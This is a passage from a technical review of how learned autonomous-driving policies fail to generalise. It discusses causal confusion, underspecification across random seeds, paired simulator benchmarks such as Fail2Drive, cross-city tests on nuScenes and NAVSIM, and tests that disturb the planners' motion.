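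### When the expert sees more than the policy

A policy can also fail because the expert acted on information that the policy never receives. Suppose ten scenes give the policy identical input. In nine of them the expert drives past a parked van at 30 km/h, and in the tenth the expert stops for a pedestrian hidden behind it. A policy trained to minimise squared error will drive at the average, 27 km/h, in all ten scenes. One trained to minimise absolute error will drive at the median, 30 km/h, even in the scene with the pedestrian. A better network cannot fix this, because nothing in its input distinguishes the tenth scene from the others.

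This happens easily in simulators, where developers often use a programmed expert that reads the exact position and speed of every road user, and train a policy to imitate it from camera and other sensor data. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, changed such an expert to make it easier to imitate. The modified expert no longer reacted to road users outside the policy's camera view. It slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and it braked for visible hazards nearby instead of relying on a precise forecast that they would miss the car.

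They trained the same model once on data from the old expert and once on the same amount of data from the new one. With the new expert's data, the average driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about 2 km, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. The new expert drove about as well as the old one, so the improvement came from giving the policy examples it could follow. Penalties add up on longer routes, which may explain part of why the gain was larger there.

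The policy also had less route information than the expert, receiving one target point at a time instead of the whole route. It often learned to steer straight for that point, even when this meant changing lanes into traffic. Nguyen and colleagues changed how the network used the target and also gave it the previous and next targets, which raised the score on the long routes to 42.1. But the car then strayed from its route more often, because the shortcut of steering for the target had also pulled it back after it drifted. Removing a shortcut can therefore expose compounding error, so testers should repeat the recovery tests after such a fix.

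With more data and sensors, their best model scored 62 on the long routes, fairly close to the expert's 73. They attribute much of the remaining gap to compounding error and the model's inability to recover after leaving the route. They leave open whether their findings apply to human demonstrations. The findings plausibly do apply to some extent, since a human driver can hear a siren or make eye contact with a cyclist, and a camera recording may capture neither.

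### Equal scores, different behaviour

Causal confusion can occur because the wrong cue gives a better score on the recordings. Sometimes the right and wrong cues give equally good scores, so the recordings do not determine which one the policy uses. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) identify this underspecification as a key reason models fail in use.

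A deliberately simple policy shows how this works:

braking = w₁p + w₂c.

Suppose a policy sets braking to w₁p + w₂c, where 1 means full braking, p is 1 if there is a pedestrian ahead and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if there is a marked crossing ahead and 0 otherwise. If every pedestrian in the recordings is on a crossing and every crossing has a pedestrian on it, then any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the recordings perfectly. Policies with different weights therefore score the same on the recordings, but they behave differently when a child steps out beside the crossing, where there are no markings ahead of the car, so p = 1 and c = 0. A policy with w₁ = 1 brakes fully, one with w₁ = 0.5 brakes half as hard, and one with w₁ = 0 drives on.

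The random seed, which sets a neural network's starting values and the order of its training data, can affect which of these policies the network learns. D'Amour and colleagues therefore train the same model several times, changing only the seed, and then run stress tests. If every model fails in the same way, the data or the task is probably the cause. If the models have similar held-out scores but differ on the stress tests, the training process is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

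Codevilla and colleagues saw something similar when they tested two driving policies that differed only in their random seed in dense traffic in a new town. One braked less readily and tended to run into the back of other cars. The other crashed less but often stopped for no good reason and ran out of time. Across twelve training runs, they estimated that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. Pretraining the network on ordinary photographs reduced their measure of variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic.

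Those results show that the seed mattered, but underspecification in the strict sense also requires similar held-out scores. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) gives a clearer example, using a robot arm. Four versions of a vision-language-action model, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, differed by about 1% in held-out error. Each version was then run in ten physical trials, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of the trials, depending on the version. For another type of model in the same study, the differences between seeds were small enough to be due to chance.

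Policies trained with reinforcement learning can vary just as much. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports catastrophe rates ranging from 8% to 50% across seeds of one method in the easy setting of a driving simulator, even though the test scenarios came from the training pool.

Results do not always vary widely between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues' best model scored 95.2 on the short routes, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 over three runs. But two policies with the same average score may still fail on different routes. Small differences between single training runs also mean little. *MOVER* (2026) warns against interpreting a gap of 2.2 millimetres in path error between two models, each trained once.

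Retraining a policy, even on the same data, produces a different policy, so test results for the old version may not apply to the new one. Testers need to test the exact version that will go into the cars. Training a few more versions with different random seeds is also useful, because the training data did not settle what to do in situations where the versions disagree.

### What more of the same recordings would fix

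Adding recordings of ordinary driving reduces compounding error, because the policy makes fewer mistakes in familiar states, but it can take a lot of data. In the worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues describe, a drive ten times as long needs a hundred times as many demonstrations to keep the loss the same. Recordings of recoveries, collected with DAgger or by disturbing the expert, address the problem much more directly.

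More recordings do not fix causal confusion if the wrong cue keeps predicting the expert's action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a robot-control case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data removes the shortcut. Codevilla and colleagues got better results in most conditions with 10 hours of driving than with 50 or 100, but all their data came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of road, so the extra hours added little variety. More recordings also don't help when the expert stops for a pedestrian the policy's sensors cannot detect. The policy needs another sensor, or an expert who slows down whenever somebody might be there.

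Underspecification goes away only if new recordings distinguish between policies that fit the existing ones equally well. In the crossing example, a single recording of a pedestrian away from the markings would fix w₁ at 1. This is the best argument for collecting data from a very large fleet, which will occasionally record such cases. Experiments with larger training sets can measure how much this helps. But rare cases have little weight in an average loss. If a million recordings of pedestrians include 100 away from a crossing, a policy that gets all 100 wrong can still agree with the expert in 99.99% of the million.

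## Simulator experiments that change one condition at a time

Testers can change one condition at a time in a simulator, but most simulator benchmarks (fixed sets of tests for comparing policies) do not do this. The CARLA simulator comes with few obstacles and scenarios, and developers usually test their policies on the same scenarios they used for training. A policy that changes lane at every set of roadworks may have learned to steer around obstacles, or it may have learned only to change lane after CARLA's warning sign.

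### Why the tests come in pairs

Results on unfamiliar roads may also reflect how easy or hard those roads are to drive. Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner on simulated city streets in Parma. It collided in 3.75% of runs on the kinds of street it was trained on and in 2.75% on unseen roads, which included motorways. They attribute the lower rate mainly to motorways having fewer tight turns and difficult encounters, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the planner handles novelty.

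In a paired test, the policy drives a route with a familiar scenario, then the same route with one thing changed, and the tester compares the scores. One pair of runs is not enough, because results in the CARLA simulator can vary even when nothing is changed. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) reports that five runs of one scenario with the same random seed produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged.

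### One hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) contains 100 such pairs of routes, set in a large CARLA town. The routes average 219 metres, short enough to trace a failure to one scenario. The changed routes cover 17 new classes of scenario. For example, an animal rather than a pedestrian crosses the road, a parked car stands at an odd angle, or roadworks are missing their warning sign. Policies tested on these scenarios must not have been trained on them.

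Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned policies, each with three random seeds. The success rate in the table is the share of routes that a policy completed without a collision or other infraction.

| Policy | Input | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
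| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | exact simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

All seven learned policies got worse, and their success rates fell by 22.8% on average. PlanT 2.0 dropped the most, even though the simulator gave it the position of every object. Better sensors would therefore not have been enough to prevent these failures.

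### Working out a generalisation gap

The percentages in the last column are relative:

gap = 100 × (S_changed − S_standard) / S_standard,

where S is the policy's score on each kind of route. For SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, this gives 100 × (55.0 − 79.3) / 79.3 = −30.6%. In percentage points the drop is 24.3.

The size of the gap depends on which score is used. SimLingo's driving score fell from 82.6 to 71.7, or by 13.2%, while its success rate fell by 31%. A collision makes the whole route count as a failure in the success rate but only takes a penalty off the driving score. Gerstenecker and colleagues also calculate the harmonic mean of the driving score D and the success rate R, 2DR / (D + R), which fell from 80.9 to 62.2, or by 23.1%.

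A policy that drives badly can also have a small gap. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, but it started at 24.7 out of 100. TCP and HiP-AD have almost the same gap in success rate, yet HiP-AD completed nearly twice as many of the changed routes. Anyone who reports a gap should also report the two scores used to calculate it.

SimLingo's 23.1% drop is also an average across very different changes. Its harmonic mean fell by 5.9% when the new object was irrelevant to its driving, and by 9.0% when it had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. The drop was 32.2% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and 64.2% when it needed behaviour rarely or never seen in training. A developer who knew only the average might collect pictures of unusual animals and fail to address the missing behaviours, which caused the largest drop.

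Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, ran SimLingo on the same routes with and without the written reasoning it produces before choosing a path. The reasoning helped on 14.5% of routes, hurt on 23.6%, and made no clear difference on the rest.

### Which changes did the harm

In their results by category, Gerstenecker and colleagues focus on HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, the four policies that drove well on the standard routes.

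These policies were fairly good at ignoring things that did not matter, such as roadworks beside the road or a printed picture of a child. Their harmonic means fell by about 4% on average. PlanT 2.0 was the weakest at this, and swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way.

The tested policies' performance fell by 7.2% when they had to slow or stop for something with an unfamiliar appearance. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. Testers should watch the runs as well as count infractions. For example, with snow or stickers on the stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo had detected the signs but stopped too far from the line, and CARLA penalised it for that.

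Steering around unfamiliar obstacles was much harder, with an average drop of 33.6%. TransFuser++ hit objects that were plainly visible in its lidar data. The roadworks tests revealed causal confusion, because some policies had learned to react to particular cues rather than to avoid whatever is in the lane. TransFuser++ relied on the main warning sign and fell from 33 to 0 without it. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones instead, and fell from 100 to 0 when they were removed and only the large warning sign remained.

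The largest drop, 53.6%, came in scenarios that required new behaviour. In one class, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car must stop and wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one of these runs, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in front of it but still planned to drive at full speed.

In another class, a large wall stands across the road. The wall shows a photograph of a road on four of the five routes and only bricks on the fifth. The harmonic mean for all four policies fell from about 100 to 0, which means that they did not complete a single run. SimLingo sometimes planned a path into the pictured road, and even identified a car in the photograph. But the picture cannot be the whole explanation, because the policies also failed at the brick wall.

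In these last results, a route with a blocked road or a wall is compared with the standard version of the same route, which has nothing on it. The change therefore adds both an unfamiliar object and a harder task, stopping and waiting. The drop shows that the policies fail at blocked roads, but it doesn't separate the effects of novelty and difficulty. The same is true of the scenario in which pedestrians walk along the lane, where SimLingo collided in 87% of runs. A factorial design would separate the two effects by using four versions of each route: a familiar object that leaves room to pass, a familiar object that blocks the road, and the same two with an unfamiliar object.

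### Why the rule-based expert barely dropped

Gerstenecker and colleagues included the rule-based expert to show that a car can complete the routes. Its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, but they had extended its rules to cover these scenarios, so the small drop doesn't show that written rules generalise where learned policies do not.

Bulat and colleagues tested the expert on a scenario that nobody had prepared it for. They placed a vending machine between 0.49 and 0.68 metres into the lane, leaving at least 2.32 metres free, which is wide enough for the car. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. So did TFv6 and BridgeDrive, two policies that had learned from the expert's demonstrations. A tester who used the expert to decide which scenarios were solvable would have wrongly excluded this one.

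### Newer policies and added safety layers

*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives Fail2Drive results for two newer policies, TFv6 and BridgeDrive. TFv6, which comes from Nguyen and colleagues' work on experts that are easier to imitate, succeeded on 93.3% of the standard routes and 70.7% of the changed ones. BridgeDrive succeeded on 95.0% and 75.0%. Both beat all seven original policies on the changed routes, but their success rates fell by 24% and 21% relative to the standard routes, about the same as the average drop for the original seven.

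Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and add software around it. The system in *AutoAgent0* checks each planned path against a separate view of the scene and looks for another manoeuvre if the path seems unsafe. With this system, BridgeDrive's success rate on the changed routes rose from 75.0% to 85.3%. Its developers also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles for this benchmark, so some of the gain may come from better detection.

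In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave learned policies a library of driving skills, such as passing an obstacle and returning to the lane. Before they used Fail2Drive to revise the skills, the library raised SimLingo's success rate on it from 67.2% to 80.0%, averaged over standard and changed routes. After the revisions, the rate reached 92.0%. The 80.0% is much better evidence about unforeseen situations, because the developers had seen the scenarios before they got the later result. They kept some routes out of the revision, and another policy's driving score rose from 79 to 92 on those, but these routes probably resemble the ones they had worked on.

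### Changing one thing by degrees

A pair of routes shows whether a change makes a policy worse, but not how large the change has to be. Bulat and colleagues therefore varied one measurement in small steps. In one series, they narrowed the gap between two parked cars from 3.64 metres to zero, testing twelve widths and running each policy three times at each width.

TFv6 usually did not try to pass when the gap was narrower than about 2.8 metres, and it stopped in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow to pass safely. SimLingo and BridgeDrive drove on at every width, even when the gap was completely closed, and BridgeDrive pushed a parked car as far as 55 metres. SimLingo had the highest average driving score on the blocked widths, 52.2, while the policies that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6. The driving score rises with progress, which here meant ramming a parked car. A generalisation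 gap based on that score could therefore shrink because a policy had become more reckless.

They also placed each of 14 objects half a metre into the lane, leaving plenty of room to pass. TFv6 passed twelve of the objects in every run but stayed behind the vending machine and the plastic chair in two of three runs each. This suggests that TFv6 reacts to what an object is as well as how much space it takes up, though four such runs out of 42 are weak evidence.

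### Changing several conditions together

Real trips often combine several changes, such as driving in a city at night in the rain. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) describe a driving environment by five factors: surroundings (rural or urban), season (all four), weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night), and what else is on the road (cars or animals). That makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. They trained policies in one combination, usually a rural road on a dry summer day with cars, and tested them with one, two or three factors changed. Their simulator, VISTA, builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. Each run lasted under seven seconds, so errors had little time to compound.

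Averaged over the policies, moving from a rural to an urban road and from day to night each lowered success by about 31%. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10%, and rain lowered it by about 7%. A change of season usually lowered it by between 10% and 15%, but going from autumn to spring lowered it by 85%. One of the autumn policies had learned from a single recorded drive, which may explain more of the 85% drop than the change of season does.

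A policy's success depended heavily on how it processed images. One that learned from the driving data alone succeeded in 63% of runs with one factor changed and 49% with three. Policies that used image features from large models trained on internet data did much better. With features from one such model, BLIP-2, the success rates were 89% and 90%, but BLIP-2 needed more than two seconds per decision, which is far too slow for driving. Features from another model, CLIP, gave an average success rate of 86% and took about four times as long as the basic network, which needed 17 milliseconds.

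The effects of separate changes were not additive. The BLIP-2 policy succeeded in every run under its training conditions. Its success rate fell by 39.4 points in the city by day and by 7.9 points on a rural road at night. Adding these gives an expected drop of 47.3 points in the city at night, but the actual drop was 15.2. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may make edges easier to see at night. However, the policy also did better in the city in the rain (80.7%) than in dry daylight (60.6%), which street lighting does not explain. VISTA rebuilds recorded drives, so changing the weather or time of day may also change the street, and the dry daytime recordings may have been harder. Fail2Drive avoids this problem because both routes in each pair use the same place.

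Some combinations of changes were far worse. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together caused an 81% drop in performance, which Mallak and Maalouf describe as more than the sum of the two effects.

The paper also notes that the BLIP-2 policy did slightly better with three changes than with two. This is weak evidence about how changes interact, because the paper tests only some of the combinations. Starting from one training condition, there are 8 ways to change one factor, 24 to change two and 34 to change three. The BLIP-2 averages cover 5, 7 and 3 of these. The city in dry daylight, where the policy did worst, is included in the averages for one and two changes but not for three.

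### More training drives, or more varied ones

Mallak and Maalouf report that going from 5 to 14 training drives raised average success on changed conditions by 11.8 points, from 45.4% to 57.2%, but the 5 drives were from spring and the 14 from summer. With summer drives in both cases, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%, for almost three times as much data. A policy trained on one autumn drive reached 51.5%, more than the policy trained on 5 spring drives.

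More varied training data helped in some conditions. Adding night drives to the BLIP-2 policy's training raised its success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, although the training still included no city drives. Its success slipped from 100% to 98.3% under the original training conditions, and from 80.7% to 78.7% in the city in the rain. Adding daytime city drives as well raised its success in the rainy city to 93.1%.

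There is weaker evidence for their advice to train on snowy winter drives if only one factor is likely to change. The winter policy succeeded in 98% of runs with one factor changed, compared with 65% for the summer policy. But only one of the 16 conditions in their detailed results differs from the winter training condition in a single factor, and the only change is that animals replace cars. The summer policy's single-factor changes included switching to the city and switching to night, so the two policies were tested on very different changes.

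### Cause, frequency and real roads

When both routes share the same place and traffic, and the difference persists over enough runs, the tester can conclude that the change caused the drop. The tester may still not know which part of the change was responsible. A hay bale differs from a parked car in colour, shape and size, so separating the effect of one of these requires another test, such as the one with 14 objects at the same distance into the lane.

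These experiments also do not show how often each change occurs in traffic. The overall risk depends on

Σ p_i f_i,

where p_i is the probability that a trip includes situation i and f_i is the probability that the policy fails in it. Simulator tests estimate f_i within the simulator and leave p_i open. Suppose 30% of trips take place at night and darkness raises the chance of failure by 8 percentage points. That adds 24,000 failures per million trips. A wall with a road painted on it, met once in a million trips, adds at most one, even if the policy hits it every time. The average drop of 22.8% in Fail2Drive reflects the mix of scenarios its designers chose, so it is not a forecast for any city.

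It is also unknown whether the same failures would happen on a real road. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer, and they describe robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for real-world robustness. It may not even be necessary for a policy trained on real images, which could fail in CARLA only because the simulated images differ from those it was trained on. The policies in the study had also seen few kinds of obstacle in training, while a company with a large fleet has recordings of many more. The results are more useful for choosing which comparisons to repeat with a real car. Removing the cones from roadworks on a closed track is cheap, and would show whether a policy meant for the road also depends on them.

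## Tests on recorded drives: new cities and larger training sets

Recorded drives let testers use real streets and traffic instead of CARLA's simulated ones, but the recordings show only what happened while a human was driving. Once a policy takes a different path from the human driver's, the tester has to decide what the other cars would have done and what the cameras would have seen.

### Turning a recording into a test

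In an open-loop test on nuScenes, a public set of drives from Boston and Singapore, the policy predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. The displacement error is the average distance between each predicted waypoint and where the human driver actually was. The "collision rate" is how often the predicted path runs into another road user in the recording, although no car, real or simulated, drives that path.

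nuPlan lets the policy drive. It combines a simulator with 1,300 hours of recorded vehicle motion, according to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). Its developers labelled the road users and traffic lights automatically, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains. The planner receives the positions of the other road users and proposes a path. A simulated controller follows the path for a moment, and the planner then plans again from wherever the car has ended up.

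The tester can choose how the other traffic behaves. In non-reactive mode, also called log replay, the other traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the tested car does, so a following car may hit the tested car if the planner brakes earlier than the human driver did. In reactive mode, a simple formula sets each vehicle's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. These vehicles brake for the tested car, but they don't drive much like people.

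Scores can change a lot depending on whether the traffic is replayed or reactive. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the human drivers' recorded paths through both modes. On nuPlan's standard validation scenarios, the human paths scored 96.4 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 82.0 with reactive traffic. The drivers had responded to the recorded traffic, and the simulated cars moved differently.

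*When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) replaced the formula that controlled the simulated traffic with a learned model and tested 14 planners. Nearly all the scores fell, although many planners handled lane changes and turns better than tests with the older traffic had suggested. In added edge cases, all the learned planners got abruptly worse once they reached their limits, while the rule-based ones maintained reasonable basic behaviour.

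NAVSIM is an intermediate method. The policy receives real sensor data and proposes a path lasting a few seconds. The simulator then moves the car along that path while the other traffic follows the recording. Since the policy gets no new images on the way, nobody has to generate any. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5(EP + TTC) + 2C) / 12,

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1. A safe and comfortable path that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 × 1.8 + 2) / 12 = 0.92, and a path that leaves the road scores 0. Unlike displacement error, this score accepts a safe path that differs from the human's and rejects an unsafe one that lies close to it.

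Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call this method closed-loop, while Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, call it open-loop. It is closer to open-loop, because the policy's path never affects the observations it receives next.

### A good NAVSIM score and poor driving

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* that DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model, scores 88.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM. Zhao and colleagues ran the NAVSIM-trained model in a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic, where its driving score was 45.3.

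The two scores are not on the same scale, because the closed-loop score also counts how much of the route the car completes, which averaged only 60%. Their separate parts are easier to compare. The score for staying on the drivable area fell from 96.1 to 85.5, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 99.2 to 95.4. Some of this drop probably comes from the harder NAVSIM scenarios that Zhao and colleagues used.

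Another possible cause is that the simulator's images look different from real ones. To isolate this effect, Zhao and colleagues changed the images while keeping the drive the same. The policy's paths got much worse, but correcting the network's internal image features recovered much of the loss. They conclude that the main problem is instead the difference between what the policy learned to do and how the car uses it. Training scores each planned path as a whole. On the road, the car follows only the first part of a path before it plans again, from the position its earlier plans led to. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drives were longer than the path the policy plans.

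Zhao and colleagues then improved the driving without retraining the model. They corrected the image features, used a different method to choose among the model's proposed paths, and kept the previous plan unless a new one was better. DiffusionDrive's score rose to 62.7, and that of another model, RAP, rose from 60.0 to 79.1. This suggests that the models had often proposed a better path than the one they chose. Before these changes, DiffusionDrive's successor, DiffusionDriveV2, scored only 31.9 in this simulator, lower than DiffusionDrive.

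### From Boston to Singapore

Tests on recorded drives usually take their training and test data from the same cities. Naeinian and colleagues separated the cities strictly. They trained an end-to-end planner on one city's nuScenes recordings and tested it in the other city without any adjustment. These are open-loop results:

| Training city | Test city | Displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
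| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |
| Both | Both | 0.69 m | 0.22% |

The Boston-trained planner's displacement error was almost ten times as large in Singapore as in Boston, and its collision rate was about nineteen times as high. Traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, which must explain some of the difference. But the Singapore-trained planner also had to switch sides, and it did only slightly worse in Boston than in Singapore.

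Naeinian and colleagues conclude that moving from Boston to Singapore is consistently harder than the reverse, but their results are less consistent than that. The table shows the version of the planner whose image network was first trained to label everyday photographs. In another version, with a different image network, the displacement error grew 6.1-fold from Boston to Singapore and 7.7-fold in the other direction. They trained each version only once, on about two hours of driving per city, so chance could account for some of these differences.

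The same caution applies to the most encouraging result from Naeinian and colleagues. They tested a version whose image network first learned from unlabelled driving images. When trained on Boston, it had an error of 0.79 metres there and only 0.95 metres in Singapore. But when they trained it on Singapore instead, its error in Singapore was 2.50 metres, which is hard to explain unless training is unstable. The unlabelled images also came from nuScenes, so the network may already have processed pictures of Singapore's streets.

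They repeated the experiment on NAVSIM with four cities. A planner trained on 12 hours of driving in Boston averaged 56.8 out of 100 in the other three cities, the best result for any single training city with this image network, even though Las Vegas supplied 73 hours, six times as much. The averages are not directly comparable because each covers a different set of test cities, but more driving in one city did not guarantee better results elsewhere.

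### Differences within one city

Fang and colleagues trained another model, SparseDrive, on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore, again open-loop.

| Test area | Displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

SparseDrive's displacement error only about doubled, compared with a tenfold increase in the other study, so how much the error grows when moving from Boston to Singapore depends heavily on the model.

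The collision rate was about five times as high in Holland Village as in Queenstown, so a single rate for Singapore would hide large differences between areas. These differences may come from a handful of scenes, however, because the standard nuScenes validation set has only 73 scenes from Singapore.

Displacement error predicted collisions poorly. One-North and Queenstown had almost the same displacement error, but the collision rate was 4.5 times as high in One-North. Fang and colleagues also selected the scenes with the strongest interactions between road users, less than 5% of the Singapore test data. In these scenes, the displacement error was 0.84 metres, lower than in any of the three districts, while the collision rate was 1.15%. This is probably because cars move slowly in crowded places. A plan covers only a few metres there, so it cannot be far from the human driver's path even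 if it leads into a pedestrian.

### Five planners in five new cities

Canevaro and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, ran closed-loop tests of planners in cities that nuPlan does not cover. They used drone recordings, which include people whom a parked van would hide from a recording car. When those people are missing from a recording, a planner that takes a different path from the car's may drive through a space that was really occupied.

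Each scenario was an 18-second piece of a recording in which a planner drove one of the recorded cars. There were 1,182 scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 180 in San Francisco and 101 in Berlin. Many contain far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's scenarios. The planners received the positions of other road users directly, so poor cameras cannot explain the results.

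| Planner | Method | nuPlan score, replayed traffic | New cities, replayed | New cities, reactive | No at-fault collision, replayed / reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 89.3% / 90.1% |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 86.0% / 83.8% |
| PLUTO | imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 89.0% / 89.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 | 78.9% / 72.0% |
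| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 89.3% / 84.4% |

On nuPlan, the five planners scored within ten points of each other. In the new cities with replayed traffic, the best scored almost 40 points higher than the worst.

The scoring was more lenient in the new cities. Under nuPlan's usual thresholds, the human drivers' paths scored about 65, because people there passed closer to each other and sometimes left their lane to give way. Canevaro and colleagues therefore relaxed several thresholds, which raised the human score to about 90. For example, a car could go 3 metres beyond the drivable area, instead of 0.3 metres, before it counted as a violation. The planners still lost many points.

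The overall averages depend on the mix of cities. Sindelfingen supplies 41% of the scenarios, and with replayed traffic PLUTO scored 11.9 there, its worst result. The Diffusion Planner did best in Sindelfingen, with 49.2, and worst in Munich, with 21.5, so no single ranking of the cities by difficulty fits all the planners. The traffic mode also mattered, since PLUTO's score in Sindelfingen rose to 50.3 with reactive traffic.

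The scenarios also provide less evidence than the same number of independent scenarios would, because successive pieces of a recording overlap by six seconds and one piece can supply several scenarios, with the planner controlling a different car in each. *G2DP* (2026) describes a separate conversion of the same drone data, which produced 411 usable scenarios, so results from the two sets may not be comparable.

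### Did the reinforcement-learning planner drive more safely?

CaRL had by far the highest score in the new cities, but it was not clearly safer. With replayed traffic, it avoided at-fault collisions exactly as often as the rule-based planner. With reactive traffic, it caused collisions in 15.6% of scenarios, compared with 9.9% for the rule-based planner and 10.7% for PLUTO.

CaRL's main advantage was that it kept moving. With replayed traffic, it covered 83% of the distance the human had driven, compared with 50% for the rule-based planner and 36% for PlanTF. This matters because a car that freezes whenever it meets a crowd is not very useful. But anyone deciding whether to release a driving policy should look at progress and collisions separately.

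Canevaro and colleagues suggest three reasons for CaRL's results. It trained for progress, safety and comfort, which the nuPlan score also measures. It learned by trial and error, so it had to recover from bad positions. It also trained with both replayed and reactive traffic. The similarity between its reward and the score may have helped it more on the test than it would on the road. But this similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the rule-based planner pursues similar goals and still lost about half its score. The study included only one reinforcement-learning planner, so its results cannot separate these causes, and the researchers leave the question open.

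### Pushing the car off its path

In a second set of tests, Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the car's motion to measure directly how well each planner recovers from small errors.

They added random errors to the planner's acceleration and steering commands. In one version, each time step had a new error that was independent of the last. In the other, the error persisted for a while, somewhat like a gust of crosswind:

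x₍k+1₎ = x_k − θx_kΔt + σ√Δt · ε_k.

Here x_k is the error at step k, Δt is the length of a step, and ε_k is a new random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The strength of the disturbance depends on σ, while θ sets how quickly the error returns towards zero. With θ set to 2 per second, an error typically lasts about half a second.

These are the scores on nuPlan's own validation scenarios with replayed traffic and the strongest disturbances, averaged over three random seeds:

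| Planner | Undisturbed | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |

The persistent errors did more harm than the independent ones, even though they were smaller at any given moment. Their typical size is σ/√(2θ), or half of σ, compared with σ for the independent errors. Independent errors partly cancel out, but a persistent error keeps pushing the car in the same direction. In one run, the car driven by the Diffusion Planner drifted from the middle of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic.

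The imitation planners had trained on artificially disturbed positions, but they still lost 29 to 42 points under persistent errors, while CaRL lost about 7. This result comes from only one reinforcement learning planner, but it is better evidence for reinforcement learning than the new-city results because the roads, traffic and scoring stayed the same and only the disturbance changed. It also fits the theory that a policy recovers better if it has trained on the consequences of its own mistakes.

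Persistent errors lowered the Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points on nuPlan's scenarios but by only about 7 in the new cities, probably because it was already failing so many of the new-city scenarios. Canevaro and colleagues say, however, that the disturbances compound the difficulty of a new city.

### Adapting to a city without local demonstrations

Developers usually prepare a policy for a new city by recording people driving there. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) instead used only a map of the lanes and general facts such as speed limits and traffic density.

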